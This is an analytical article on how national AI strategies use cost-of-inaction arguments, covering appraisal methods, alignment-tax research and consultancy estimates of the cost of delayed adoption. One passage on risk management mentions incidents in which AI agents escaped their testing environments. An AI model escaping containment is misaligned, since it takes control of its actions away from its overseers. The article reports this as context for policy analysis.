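# Cost-of-inaction arguments in national AI strategies and how they treat safety

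## National AI strategies and the argument from the cost of inaction

A national AI strategy, which some governments call an action plan or a basic plan, is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these documents make an economic case for AI, and many do so by describing what a country loses if it holds back. The plainest version is in New Zealand's July 2025 strategy, where the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) writes that the cost of inaction "may exceed the investment required for effective AI adoption".

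The argument from the cost of inaction compares a future in which the country acts with one in which it does not. Its strength depends on what would happen anyway, and on whether testing and oversight count as part of the action or as something that slows it down.

### What a strategy contains and what it can bind

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025), in *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for policymakers, distinguish between strategy, policy and governance, terms that officials often use interchangeably. A strategy sets a vision and priorities. A policy turns these into specific rules and initiatives. Governance is the set of frameworks and mechanisms that keep the development and use of AI responsible. In the roughly 30 strategies they analysed, most governments want to achieve economic gains and spread them across regions and social groups,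 and responsible use is a recurring theme. The strategies usually also name priority sectors, such as health or farming, and include plans for skills, data and computing power. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared 25 strategies closely and found that most follow a "pro-innovation paradigm", in which the state supports firms and researchers and adopts AI in its own services.

Radu counts more than 80 countries that released a national AI strategy between 2017 and mid-2025. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya give "over 75", from a 2024 source. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, but it includes many kinds of AI policy, so that figure is not a count of strategies.

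Rich countries were the first to adopt national AI strategies. By 2023 two thirds of developed economies had one, compared with 30% of developing countries and 12% of the least developed, according to eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade and development body. The balance has since begun to shift. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024, and recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Costa Rica. A few African governments adopted strategies earlier. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists Mauritius in 2018, Egypt in 2020, and Rwanda and Tunisia in 2022. Very few low-income countries have published a strategy so far.

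A national AI strategy on its own creates no legal duties for firms, and any force it has comes from other instruments. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy that maps AI policies, separates legally binding texts from guidance and from voluntary principles. In July 2025 the White House released America's AI Action Plan, which records what the administration wants, together with three executive orders that direct federal agencies on data centres, exports and government procurement. In Britain the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* as 50 recommendations, which became commitments when the government published a formal response promising to act on all of them.

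Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who rank 195 governments on AI readiness for the consultancy Oxford Insights, report that many places with an AI strategy still have gaps in dedicated AI funding. Stanford HAI tells readers to treat the spread of strategies as a sign of policy intent, not of progress.

A government can use a strategy to direct its own departments, steer its purchasing and announce bills, but it cannot use one to make a parliament pass those bills, a later government keep the plan, or a company buy software. MBIE, which calls adoption an economic necessity, acknowledges that it is up to businesses, not government, to see the opportunity and invest in it. One country can also have several documents with conflicting approaches. Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures* puts the United States in a growth-oriented group on the basis of the 2025 Action Plan, but notes that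 the administration's March 2026 legislative recommendations would put it in a different group.

### How to count the cost of inaction

The phrase belongs to policy appraisal, the practice of weighing options before a government picks one. An appraiser describes what will happen if the government does nothing new (the do-nothing baseline), describes an alternative, and takes the difference:

cost of inaction = net benefit of the alternative − net benefit of the baseline

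*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, calls the baseline "business as usual" and warns officials that this does not mean nothing happens. People and firms still pursue their own aims, and public bodies still spend their existing budgets. Only the results that an intervention adds, called "additionality", count in its favour, while results that would have happened anyway are "deadweight".

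Suppose, for example, that a government expects AI to add 10 billion a year to national income by 2035 if it runs an adoption programme costing 1 billion a year, and 7 billion a year if it leaves firms to themselves. The cost of inaction is then 2 billion a year, which is the extra 3 billion minus the cost of the programme. A strategy that puts the cost of inaction at the full 10 billion wrongly counts as lost the gains that firms would have made without the programme. According to the Green Book, government action looks "unduly attractive" if officials overestimate the costs and risks of business as usual. Underestimating them has the opposite effect.

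A second trap is comparing inaction with only one alternative. The Green Book tells officials to start from a wide range of options and keep business as usual in the comparison as a benchmark. Suppose the same government considers a version of its programme that requires testing before hospitals or benefit offices use a system. The delay might reduce the net benefit from 9 billion to 8 billion, or the testing might prevent failures and raise it to 10 billion. In either case, both the tested and untested programmes beat business as usual, which yields 7 billion. Comparing each programme with inaction gives a reason to act but doesn't show which programme is better. A government needs further premises to use the cost of inaction as a reason for cutting safety work.

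MBIE's sentence compares the cost of inaction with the investment required. Harm from the adopted systems is also a cost and belongs in the same comparison, even though nobody budgets for it. The Green Book calls for including such risk costs. To correct for optimism bias, a proven tendency in appraisals, it also requires officials to raise their estimates of costs and project durations and lower their estimates of benefits.

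### The same argument in climate policy and in AI

The best-known use of the argument was a case for caution. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern completed a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. He estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, and perhaps 20% or more if a wider range of risks was counted, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. In the Stern Review, inaction meant continuing to burn fossil fuels, a useful and profitable activity, and action meant restraining it.

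The size of the estimate was disputed from the start. The economist William Nordhaus objected that it rested on a very low discount rate (the rate used to reduce the value of future costs and benefits), and that the case for drastic immediate cuts would not survive a rate closer to market returns. Defenders answered that the assumptions could be changed in either direction, and that urgent action would look unwarranted only if a whole series of choices were biased towards a low figure. The two sides disagreed about the argument's inputs, but neither objected to its form.

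In AI strategies, "inaction" usually means not adopting AI, so the cost-of-inaction argument favours speed. The foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes the argument strongly. In it, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, writes that the costs of "defensiveness or passivity" are too high for developing countries. As evidence, he notes that Britain was roughly four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. This comparison is a weak measure of the cost of passivity, because India was under British rule for much of that period and did not choose its own industrial policy.

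Gill also lists dangers, including lost call-center jobs, strained electricity and water supplies, dependence on foreign technology, misinformation and political repression, and concludes that they only strengthen the case for immediate action. This is plausible for some of them; a country that adopts AI late may well end up more dependent on foreign suppliers, for example. It is much less plausible for misinformation or repression, which come from the use of AI and could grow with it. Gill treats all these dangers as reasons to hurry, without distinguishing between them, whereas Stern counted the harms of an activity as a reason to restrain it.

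The definition of action can shift even within one institution's argument. In the press release for the same report, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank says a century's development is possible in a decade if governments swiftly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. By that standard, a government could buy a great deal of AI and still be inactive if it left those gaps open.

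The cost-of-inaction argument also supports acting on AI risk, where inaction means leaving the risks unaddressed. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) wrote *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* after several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their testing environments. They argue that policymakers must either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm. This version of the argument is at a disadvantage in a budget debate, because a finance ministry can put a figure on slow adoption, even if the figure is unreliable. Régis and her co-authors hold that nobody can reliably estimate how likely many AI harms are or how bad they would be, so they recommend reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt. These recommendations produce no percentage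 of national income to compare with the estimated cost of slow adoption.

### The argument against safety work, premise by premise

Safety work means the testing, research, standards, oversight and rules that are meant to prevent harm from AI systems. To get from the cost of inaction to the view that a country should do little of it, one needs something like this:

1. Adoption brings large gains, and countries that adopt late lose them.
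2. Safety work delays adoption.
3. Safety work does not repay the delay through wider or more lasting adoption.
4. Mistakes made by moving early can be repaired cheaply.

Therefore a country should keep safety work to a minimum.

A little algebra shows what each premise does. Let *D* be the loss from each month of delay and *t* the number of months that a piece of safety work adds. Let *A* be what the work brings in through wider or more lasting adoption, and *H* the harm it prevents. Leaving aside what the work itself costs, it is worth doing when

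*A* + *H* > *D* × *t*

Premise 1 makes *D* large and premise 2 makes *t* greater than zero, so the right-hand side of the inequality is substantial. Premise 3 sets *A* near zero. Premise 4 keeps *H* small, because a cheap repair limits the damage that testing could have prevented. If all four premises hold, the inequality fails for most safety work and the conclusion follows.

It can fail at any of the four points. If the testing runs alongside other preparations that take just as long, such as training staff or cleaning up data, then *t* is zero and the size of *D* does not matter. If customers avoid systems they do not trust, *A* may outweigh the delay even if every mistake is cheap to fix. *H* also needs care because it includes harm to people who neither sold nor bought the system. A supplier may correct its software overnight while a person who wrongly lost a benefit payment waits months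 to get it back.

The premises can also be true to different degrees. Six weeks of checks on a system that sets insulin doses and two years of licensing for a tool that drafts letters are both safety work, but one could accept the cost-of-inaction argument against the licensing and still reject it against the checks.

Few strategies state all four premises. The first appears everywhere, but the others tend to stay implicit, and a government can accept the first without accepting the rest. Gill's foreword, for example, is as urgent as any national strategy, yet it warns that an AI tool that works in one country may fail in another unless someone adapts it to local languages, institutions and ways of working. Its main advice is to make such adaptations. For public services such as medicine and the courts, the report recommends predictive AI in back-office functions over generative AI in direct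 contact with the public. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with premise 3. Later sections test each premise.

### Safety, reliability, assurance and regulation

Both supporters and critics of "safety" in AI policy often use the word for four separate things. A lift in an office building has all of them:

- Safety is protection from harm. The lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable fails.
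- Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do in the conditions where people use it. The lift comes when someone presses the button, including on a busy Monday morning.
- Assurance is independent checking that a system performs as claimed, and the evidence this produces. An inspector examines the lift and signs a certificate.
- Regulation is a set of binding rules. The law obliges the owner to have the lift inspected.

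Safety and reliability are different properties, and an AI system can have one without the other. The same is true of a lift that has run for ten years without a fault but may have worn brakes that nobody has checked. The World Bank describes a medical AI in Nigeria, trained on data from wealthy countries, that recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. This was mainly a reliability failure, since the system did not suit the place where clinics used it and could have wasted a lot of money without injuring any patients. The G7's guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, which Bjurman Bergman and Appaya summarise in their handbook, list risk management and safety under one heading and robustness and reliability under another.

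Countries mix the four in different proportions. The World Bank finds that governments at every income level struggle to enforce data protection rules, even where the law is strong. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of the public agencies it surveyed had no mechanism for evaluating how their AI performs. Rich countries have gaps too. Most OECD members have an AI strategy, oversight bodies and training programmes for government, but only 28% systematically assess the effects of the AI their governments use, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*. A country with no AI law can still have plenty of assurance if hospitals, banks and ministries refuse to buy systems without it. How strictly a government plans to regulate AI therefore doesn't determine whether systems are tested.

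## Safety as a cost, as an aid to adoption, or left out

The case for or against safety work depends largely on *A*, the benefit the work produces through wider or more lasting adoption. A government writing a strategy can assume *A* is zero, assume it is positive, or make its economic case without considering safety.

- The speed-tax assumption is that safety work takes time from adoption and gives nothing back to it: *t* is above zero and *A* is zero.
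- The enabler assumption is that safety work raises the speed, breadth or durability of adoption: *A* is above zero, or *t* is negative because people can start sooner.
- Omission is making the economic case for AI with no place in it for safety or reliability, so that neither *t* nor *A* comes up.

The two assumptions concern only adoption, and neither settles how much safety work a country should do. A minister who accepts the speed-tax assumption can still insist on testing because of *H*, the harm it prevents. People likewise defend speed limits, which make journeys longer, because they save lives. A minister who accepts the enabler assumption may fund only the checks that buyers notice and neglect harm to people who never chose the system.

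The assumption that safety aids adoption is also compatible with delay, because safety work may hold up the first users and still raise adoption overall if cautious buyers join later or fewer users give up after a failure. It may also let adoption start sooner, for example when a hospital accepts an independent certificate instead of running its own six-month trial.

### A ten-year example

In this example with invented numbers, an AI system is useful for ten years, and one unit of benefit is a year of use by everyone who could benefit from it. If a country adopts the system at once and half of the potential users keep it after the trial stage, the country gets 10 × 0.5 = 5 units. If the country first spends a year on safety work and 70% then keep the system, it gets 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 units. The year's delay loses 0.5 units, but the extra 20 percentage points of users add 1.8 units over the remaining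 nine years.

In general, with a useful life of *T* years, a delay of *d* years and a lasting adoption level of *L*₀ without the safety work, the delay pays if the new level *L*₁ satisfies

*L*₁ > *L*₀ × *T* / (*T* − *d*)

For a one-year delay in the example, that means lasting adoption above 55.6%. The threshold rises with the length of the delay:

| Delay | Lasting adoption needed to match 50% from the start |
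|---|---|
| 3 months | 51.3% |
| 1 year | 55.6% |
| 2 years | 62.5% |
| 5 years | 100% |

The speed-tax assumption amounts to fixing *L*₁ at 50% regardless of how much safety work is done. The country then gets 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 units, and each further month of delay lowers the total. Someone who rejects the assumption has to show that a year of testing would raise lasting adoption by at least 5.6 points. That is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between a diagnostic tool and a spelling checker.

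Two other inputs can strengthen the case for speed. If 90% of potential users would keep the untested system anyway, a one-year delay would need 100% adoption to break even. A short useful life also raises the threshold, to 75% in the example if the product is obsolete after three years. This matters for AI because new models arrive every few months, although testing methods and trained inspectors can often be used for the next model too.

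The example also simplifies by having adoption reach its lasting level immediately and valuing every year equally. It omits both the harm that safety work prevents and the cost of that work. The models economists use to estimate the cost of delay relax some of these simplifications.

### The alignment tax and the cost of bad rules

AI researchers use a similar expression, "alignment tax", in a different sense. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, defines the term as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend) compared with building an unaligned one. This cost may take the form of extra working time, extra computing power or lost performance. The loss of performance could range from none, which would leave developers no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to total.

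Researcher Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when ChatGPT was new, separates the performance lost to alignment from the development effort and the time before deployment that it adds. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

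*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) expresses the performance part as a subtraction:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. The result can be negative. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that people on average preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 65% of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

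The loss may also vary between countries. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse. Another AI model picked the more helpful answer to each of 1,800 prompts in six languages, all harmless but worded in ways that might trigger a refusal. In most cases the modified copy won more often in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai than in English. On two of the three sets of prompts, refusals explained little of this difference, and the safety-trained models lost mainly because their answers were less detailed and less usable. Because the study measured how often one answer was better, not by how much, it is better evidence of unequal treatment than of the size of the loss.

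None of this establishes a speed tax on a country. An alignment tax falls on one model and its developer, while the speed-tax assumption is about how widely and how soon a country uses AI. A model might score two points lower on a benchmark after alignment training but sell better because hospitals trust it, or it might lose no performance and then wait eighteen months for a licence.

Leike gives an example in which safeguards seem to have lost a developer users. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the rivals saw wider adoption. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Even if the safeguards did drive users away, those users switched to other image generators, so adoption of the technology did not slow. The alignment tax still matters to governments because,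 as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out, developers are more likely to use a safety technique when the tax is low. When it is high, a government that wants the technique used may have to require it or pay for it.

The speed-tax assumption covers safety work in general, including voluntary testing and public research. It also differs from the view, which almost everyone holds, that badly designed rules are costly. Two agencies may demand the same test in different formats, or a regulator may take a year to answer a letter, and removing such delays does not reduce safety. Objections of this kind concern particular rules, so others can check them rule by rule. A government that identifies a duplicated test, abolishes it and pays for a shared laboratory is acting on the enabler assumption, even if it describes this as cutting red tape.

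### How to tell which assumption a government makes

Governments seldom state their assumption outright, but a reader can usually infer it from the verbs, the chapter and the money.

The verb test starts with sentences that mention both safety and growth, or close equivalents such as testing and adoption. Verbs such as "burden", "hamper" and "hold back" point to a speed tax, in which safety slows growth, while "enable", "unlock" and "underpin" point to the enabler assumption, in which safety supports it. "Balance" is closer to the speed tax because it implies that more of one means less of the other. Where only "and" or "while" joins the two, the drafters have not said how they are related.

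*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda rather than a national strategy, very clearly presents safety as an aid to adoption. It argues that a trusted ecosystem, with safety research as a key part, will help people "embrace AI with confidence" and give "maximal space for innovation" while avoiding a backlash. This links safety to both how widely AI is adopted and how long that adoption lasts.

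The placement test is based on where safety appears in a strategy. Many strategies have one chapter on growth and another on ethics or responsible use. If safety appears only in the ethics chapter, the government has left it out of its economic case, which counts as omission however long the ethics chapter is. The government is then forecasting productivity as if systems will work as intended, without allowing for what it takes to get them to work.

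The last test, the resource test, is whether any money, staff or deadline follows. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable scale for this, scoring each element of a country's AI policy from 1 to 5. A policy that acknowledges an issue without a specific commitment or a responsible actor gets a 2, and a 5 requires a named actor, a procedure and a defined scope. Growth language or a general promise that the public will accept AI is not enough for a high score. The scoring covers everything a government has in force, not just its best-known document, because a safety institute may get its budget from a separate law.

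The tests can give different results. A prime minister might call safety the foundation of growth in a strategy's foreword, while the action list contains forty measures for adoption and none for safety testing. In that case the action list is better evidence of what the government assumes, because officials will carry it out.

### Hard wording

The most common difficulty is interpreting the word "proportionate". In principle it means matching the effort to the risk, which anyone can accept, including people who think safety work helps adoption. The interpretation depends on whether the government ever uses the word to ask for more safety work. If it wants heavier checks for some systems as well as lighter ones for others, it is using proportionality as a rule for weighing *H*, which doesn't imply that safety is a speed tax. If all its examples are of checks to remove, it is more likely to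 be treating safety as a speed tax.

A "pro-innovation" government may think that innovators need fewer rules, or that they need clear rules and a place to test. Radu found a "pro-innovation paradigm" dominant but recorded ethics and regulatory orientation separately, so a country can fit the paradigm with either view.

When applied to "trust", the enabler assumption holds only if safety work makes systems more dependable, people learn of this, and they use the systems more as a result. A government can also try to raise trust directly, through advertising or awareness weeks, without changing the systems. That may be sensible if the systems are already good. Otherwise the campaign encourages people to rely on something that may fail them, and it is not safety work. Even the scale of Prabhakar and colleagues does not fully separate safety work from efforts to raise trust directly, because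 it counts communication and consultation, alongside credible assurance, as concrete measures for public trust.

Consulting the public is another way to build trust, but governments have done it poorly. *Missing Persons*, a study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, found that few governments encouraged citizens to comment on their national AI strategies. Those who did comment generally already knew about AI.

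China's interim measures for governing AI are also hard to classify. Chatham House reports that they refer to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". This ranks the two equally, but is compatible with believing either that security slows development or that it helps. In the measures, "security" also covers regime stability and control over data, which go well beyond safety work as defined here.

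Some governments praise safety in general terms but leave it out of the budget. The wording of such a strategy treats safety as an aid to adoption, but its spending comes close to leaving safety out. This conclusion depends on whether anything else in the strategy is funded, because a strategy with no budget at all reveals little about how the government views safety. The evidence is clearest when adoption programmes have sums and dates and safety has neither.

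### What studies of many strategies have counted

The largest recent study is *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies from 205 states and territories and found 95 countries with one. After excluding documents that were inaccessible or not in English, they analysed 74 national documents and three regional ones. They read these once to build a list of codes for goals, approaches and principles, then again to copy out the passages that supported each code and mark it as present or absent.

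Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national research, 68 include ethical AI use, 61 include building capacity, and 59 include becoming an AI leader. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation.

The 92% is for "ethical AI use", a broad code with ten narrower ones beneath it, including privacy, transparency, trust, "safe and responsible AI" and reliability. A strategy could therefore qualify on privacy alone, without mentioning safety. The paper's text gives no total for safety or reliability, but Faveri and Bhasin report a notable increase in mentions of reliability after 2020. The number of documents alone would explain only a small rise, since 35 of their strategies date from 2017 to 2020 and 39 from later years. They warn, however, that counts for single years can mislead, because 18 strategies date from 2019 and only three from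 2017.

A smaller study, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), examined whether national strategies link their objectives to policy instruments. Two researchers independently coded each strategy and scored each link from 0 to 3, with 3 for an explicit account of how the objective and instrument connect. Their agreement was acceptable (a kappa of 0.78 for identifying elements and 0.72 for scoring links, where 1 is perfect agreement). Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95% of the strategies and ethical or responsible AI in 85%. The most common mismatch was an ethical objective with no instrument to carry it out, or only a vague one, while economic competitiveness had an explicit link to research funding in 85% of strategies.

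This is the best cross-national evidence that governments often praise responsible AI without providing for it, but it has weaknesses. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15-20" strategies but list 20, none later than September 2021, so the results cover only the years before ChatGPT. Their twelve objectives do not list safety or reliability separately.

The 2026 mapping by Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, which Spill republished, covers the latest strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) by content rather than keywords, and grouped countries with similar profiles into four archetypes. Safety is not one of the themes, and the main axis sets ethics-and-regulation language against growth-and-innovation language. A strategy that argued throughout that testing drives growth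 would score on both sides and land in the middle, next to one that discussed regulation and growth in unrelated chapters. The axis has a trade-off built into it, so it cannot detect the assumption that safety aids adoption.

A country's archetype is a poor guide to its argument, as New Zealand shows. Its government wrote one of the bluntest statements of the cost of inaction, yet the mapping places the country with France and Germany in a group named for ethics and regulation.

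Earlier comparisons covered other topics. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) compared the role governments take on in 22 countries and the European Union, and found considerable variation. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rated strategies high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management, and grouped them by their ratings.

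None of the three studies (Faveri and Bhasin, Azin and Zandhessami, and Antoine and Chalmers) coded how governments relate safety to growth. Faveri and Bhasin come closest, with one code for regulation that favours innovation and another for regulation that addresses safety and ethical risks. But a strategy with both codes might present the two aims as compatible or as conflicting. These studies therefore don't show what share of governments assume that safety slows growth.

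Word counts would not fill the gap, because "safety rules must not slow our firms" and "safety rules will win our firms customers" contain the same keywords but link safety to growth in opposite directions. Counts also rise with document length, and in several languages, including Spanish, German and Chinese, one word covers both safety and security. Prabhakar and colleagues use keyword searches only to find candidate passages, then read the surrounding text to decide whether a provision applies and whom it binds. To measure the assumptions, coders would have to use the context of every passage that links safety to growth to record the direction of the link and any resources that support it.

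### Strategies that come close to omission

Few strategies seem to leave out safety entirely. Six of the 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's sample lack the code for ethical AI use, but the paper does not name them, and they might still mention safety elsewhere.

The nearest named cases are in Africa. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the full strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every one. They rated the emphasis on safety, defined broadly to include ethics, governance and risk management, as low in six: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. They judged that all of these except Mauritania's had substantive detail on institutions and implementation, so a general lack of detail does not explain the other five low ratings.

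Côte d'Ivoire's strategy perhaps comes closest to leaving safety out. Iluobe and Selvan rate it as enthusiastic in tone, high on development and low on safety, and they give the country's official speeches and press releases the same ratings. Since they rate safety as low rather than absent, and the ratings are two readers' judgements, this is near-omission at most. The rating also does not show whether the little the government wrote on safety is part of its economic case.

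A country's strategy and speeches can differ in how they treat safety. Ethiopia's strategy is rated medium to high for safety, but its speeches are rated low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." In this cost-of-inaction argument, he ranks inaction as a greater danger than AI but does not say whether guarding against one worsens the other.

Iluobe and Selvan consider the argument that a state short of clinics, schools and electricity may reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury, leave it for later and spend its few skilled officials on something more urgent. They reply that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present, and that decisions about infrastructure and standards become hard to reverse. They call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". Their ratings cannot establish this, because they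 measure how much attention governments give to each subject, not how safety work affects adoption. The shortage of officials is real, and a ministry with three AI specialists has fewer people to roll out systems when some of them are writing test standards. It could borrow tests from abroad, but Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

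## How the cost of delay is calculated

The first premise of the argument against safety work is that late adopters lose large gains. Whether it holds depends on *D*, the loss from each month of delay. Consultancies hired by Google and Microsoft produced the most quoted figures for the EU and the UK, using much the same method.

### From tasks to national income

Implement Consulting Group's *Beyond the hype* (2024), a study of the EU that Google commissioned, covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. It follows a method that the economists Briggs and Kodnani developed at the investment bank Goldman Sachs:

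1. Classify tasks. The analysts take 39 work activities, such as getting information, from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and estimate how much of each one AI could do. They assume it can do nothing above level 4 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 7.
2. Add up the tasks in each job. In 32% of EU jobs, AI could do less than a tenth of the work. In 61% it could do between a tenth and a half, and in 7% half or more.
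3. Turn saved time into output. Workers in the 61% get more done. Workers whom AI displaces from the 7% find new jobs that are slightly less productive, and total employment stays the same.
4. Apply an adoption curve. Use of a new technology tends to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join, which gives an S-shaped line. The gains in each year depend on how far up the line the country is.

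The consultancy BCG has a British version. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* boils the method down to one multiplication for each sector:

gain = productivity uplift × share of tasks exposed to AI × change in adoption

If AI makes people 20% more productive at the tasks it can help with, those tasks are 40% of the work, and adoption rises from zero to half of firms, the sector becomes 4% more productive (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04).

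Any of the three factors could depend on safety work. For example, staff who have to check every answer save less time, and a bank that distrusts a system will give it fewer tasks or none. The analysts fix all three factors in advance, mostly on the assumption that things go well, and the formula has no term for the cost of a failure. Implement assumes that AI "lives up to its promise" as the most radical breakthrough in decades. BCG reviewed over 175 sources on productivity, kept 90 results it found credible, and says it deliberately focused on the gains from "getting this right".

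### What a five-year delay does to the curve

Implement Consulting Group estimates that widespread AI adoption would add 8% to the EU's GDP in ten years, or €1.2–1.4 trillion a year. With a five-year delay, the gain in that same year would be only 2%, which is what the EU would have reached in year five without the delay.

To see what happens after year ten, one needs the rest of the curve. A common formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

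*B*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

*B*(*t*) is the benefit in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling it approaches, *m* is the year it reaches half that ceiling, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. With a delay of *d* years, the loss in year *t* is *B*(*t*) − *B*(*t* − *d*).

Implement expects adoption to reach only 50% in the mid-2030s and to take 20 to 25 years in all, and it notes in its annex that only part of the long-run gain arrives in the first ten years. The 8% is therefore about half of the full effect, which puts the ceiling near 16%. A logistic curve with that ceiling, passing through 2% in year 5 and 8% in year 10, is steepest in year 10, when it rises by about 1.6 points a year. The fit is good, since Implement gives 1.4 points for the peak year and also places it about ten years out. If the ceiling were 8.5% instead, the curve would be steepest in year six or seven. The gap between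 the punctual and the delayed EU would then shrink from 6 points in year 10 to about 0.5 in year 15, and the delay would hardly matter after that.

| Year | On time (% of GDP) | Five years late (% of GDP) | Gap (points) | Gap if the ceiling were 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
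| 25 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On the better-fitting curve, the gap is widest between years 12 and 13, at about 7 points, and closes by year 25. The total loss approaches *K* × *d*, or five years of the full benefit, which equals 80% of one year's GDP before discounting. Implement's headline stops at year ten, when less than a third of this loss has occurred. The delay therefore costs more than the headline suggests, but the loss isn't permanent because the late country eventually reaches the same ceiling.

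The same formula gives the cost of smaller delays. Suppose a testing requirement delays uses of AI that account for 5% of the full benefit by six months. The loss is 5% of 16% for half a year, or 0.4% of one year's GDP, which is around €65 billion for the EU. Any safety measure would need large benefits to make up for that loss, though it is far smaller than the loss from a five-year delay to all uses of AI, which is what Implement models. Implement's scenario doesn't specify a cause for the delay, but elsewhere the study lists several things that could slow adoption, including strict regulation as well as a lack of skills and companies' failure to change their habits.

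In another of Implement's scenarios, the EU adopts AI on time but fails to retrain and re-employ its workers, and the gain in year ten drops from 8% to 5%. That loss is half as large as the one Implement estimates for a five-year delay.

### Gross and net gains

The 8% is a gross figure. Implement Consulting Group estimates an average boost to productivity growth of 0.8 percentage points a year over the decade. It then subtracts 0.45 points because firms that buy generative AI will spend less on other information technology, and 0.15 because productivity growth is slowing anyway. That leaves 0.2 points, which raises growth in the euro area from 1.1% to 1.3% a year.

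The 0.45 points are growth that other technology would have brought without generative AI. The Green Book calls this deadweight, and it doesn't belong in a cost of inaction. The slowdown shouldn't be deducted, because it would happen with or without AI and so doesn't reduce what AI adds. Deducting only the deadweight leaves 0.35 points a year, or about 3.5% of GDP after ten years. If the same proportion is deducted for a delayed EU, the six-point gap in year ten shrinks to about 2.6 points. That is still a serious loss, but a politician who quotes "8% against 2%" more than doubles it.

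### The British version, and what worried the firms

*Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which Microsoft commissioned from the consultancy Public First, uses a similar method. Public First asked the language model GPT-4 to judge whether AI could significantly cut the time needed for more than 17,000 combinations of tasks and occupations. It then assumed that AI would take about 20 years to spread through the economy, starting in 2022. On this basis, it estimated that AI would raise GDP by £550 billion by 2035. If full roll-out took five years longer, the gain in 2035 would be over £150 billion smaller.

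Public First estimates a loss of just over a quarter, compared with Implement's three quarters. Much of the difference comes from how they define a five-year delay. Implement moves the whole adoption curve five years later, whereas Public First stretches it, so that the country starts on time but adopts more slowly. Suppose adoption takes 20 years to rise from 1% to 99% and reaches 80% by 2035. If the same rise took 25 years, adoption would reach only 55% by 2035, losing just under a third of the gain, which is close to Public First's figure. Starting five years late would lose nearly two thirds.

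Microsoft's announcement, *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*, warns that "delaying" roll-out could cost the UK £150 billion by 2035. This figure, from Public First, is the shortfall in 2035 alone, but a reader could easily take it for a total over the years up to 2035.

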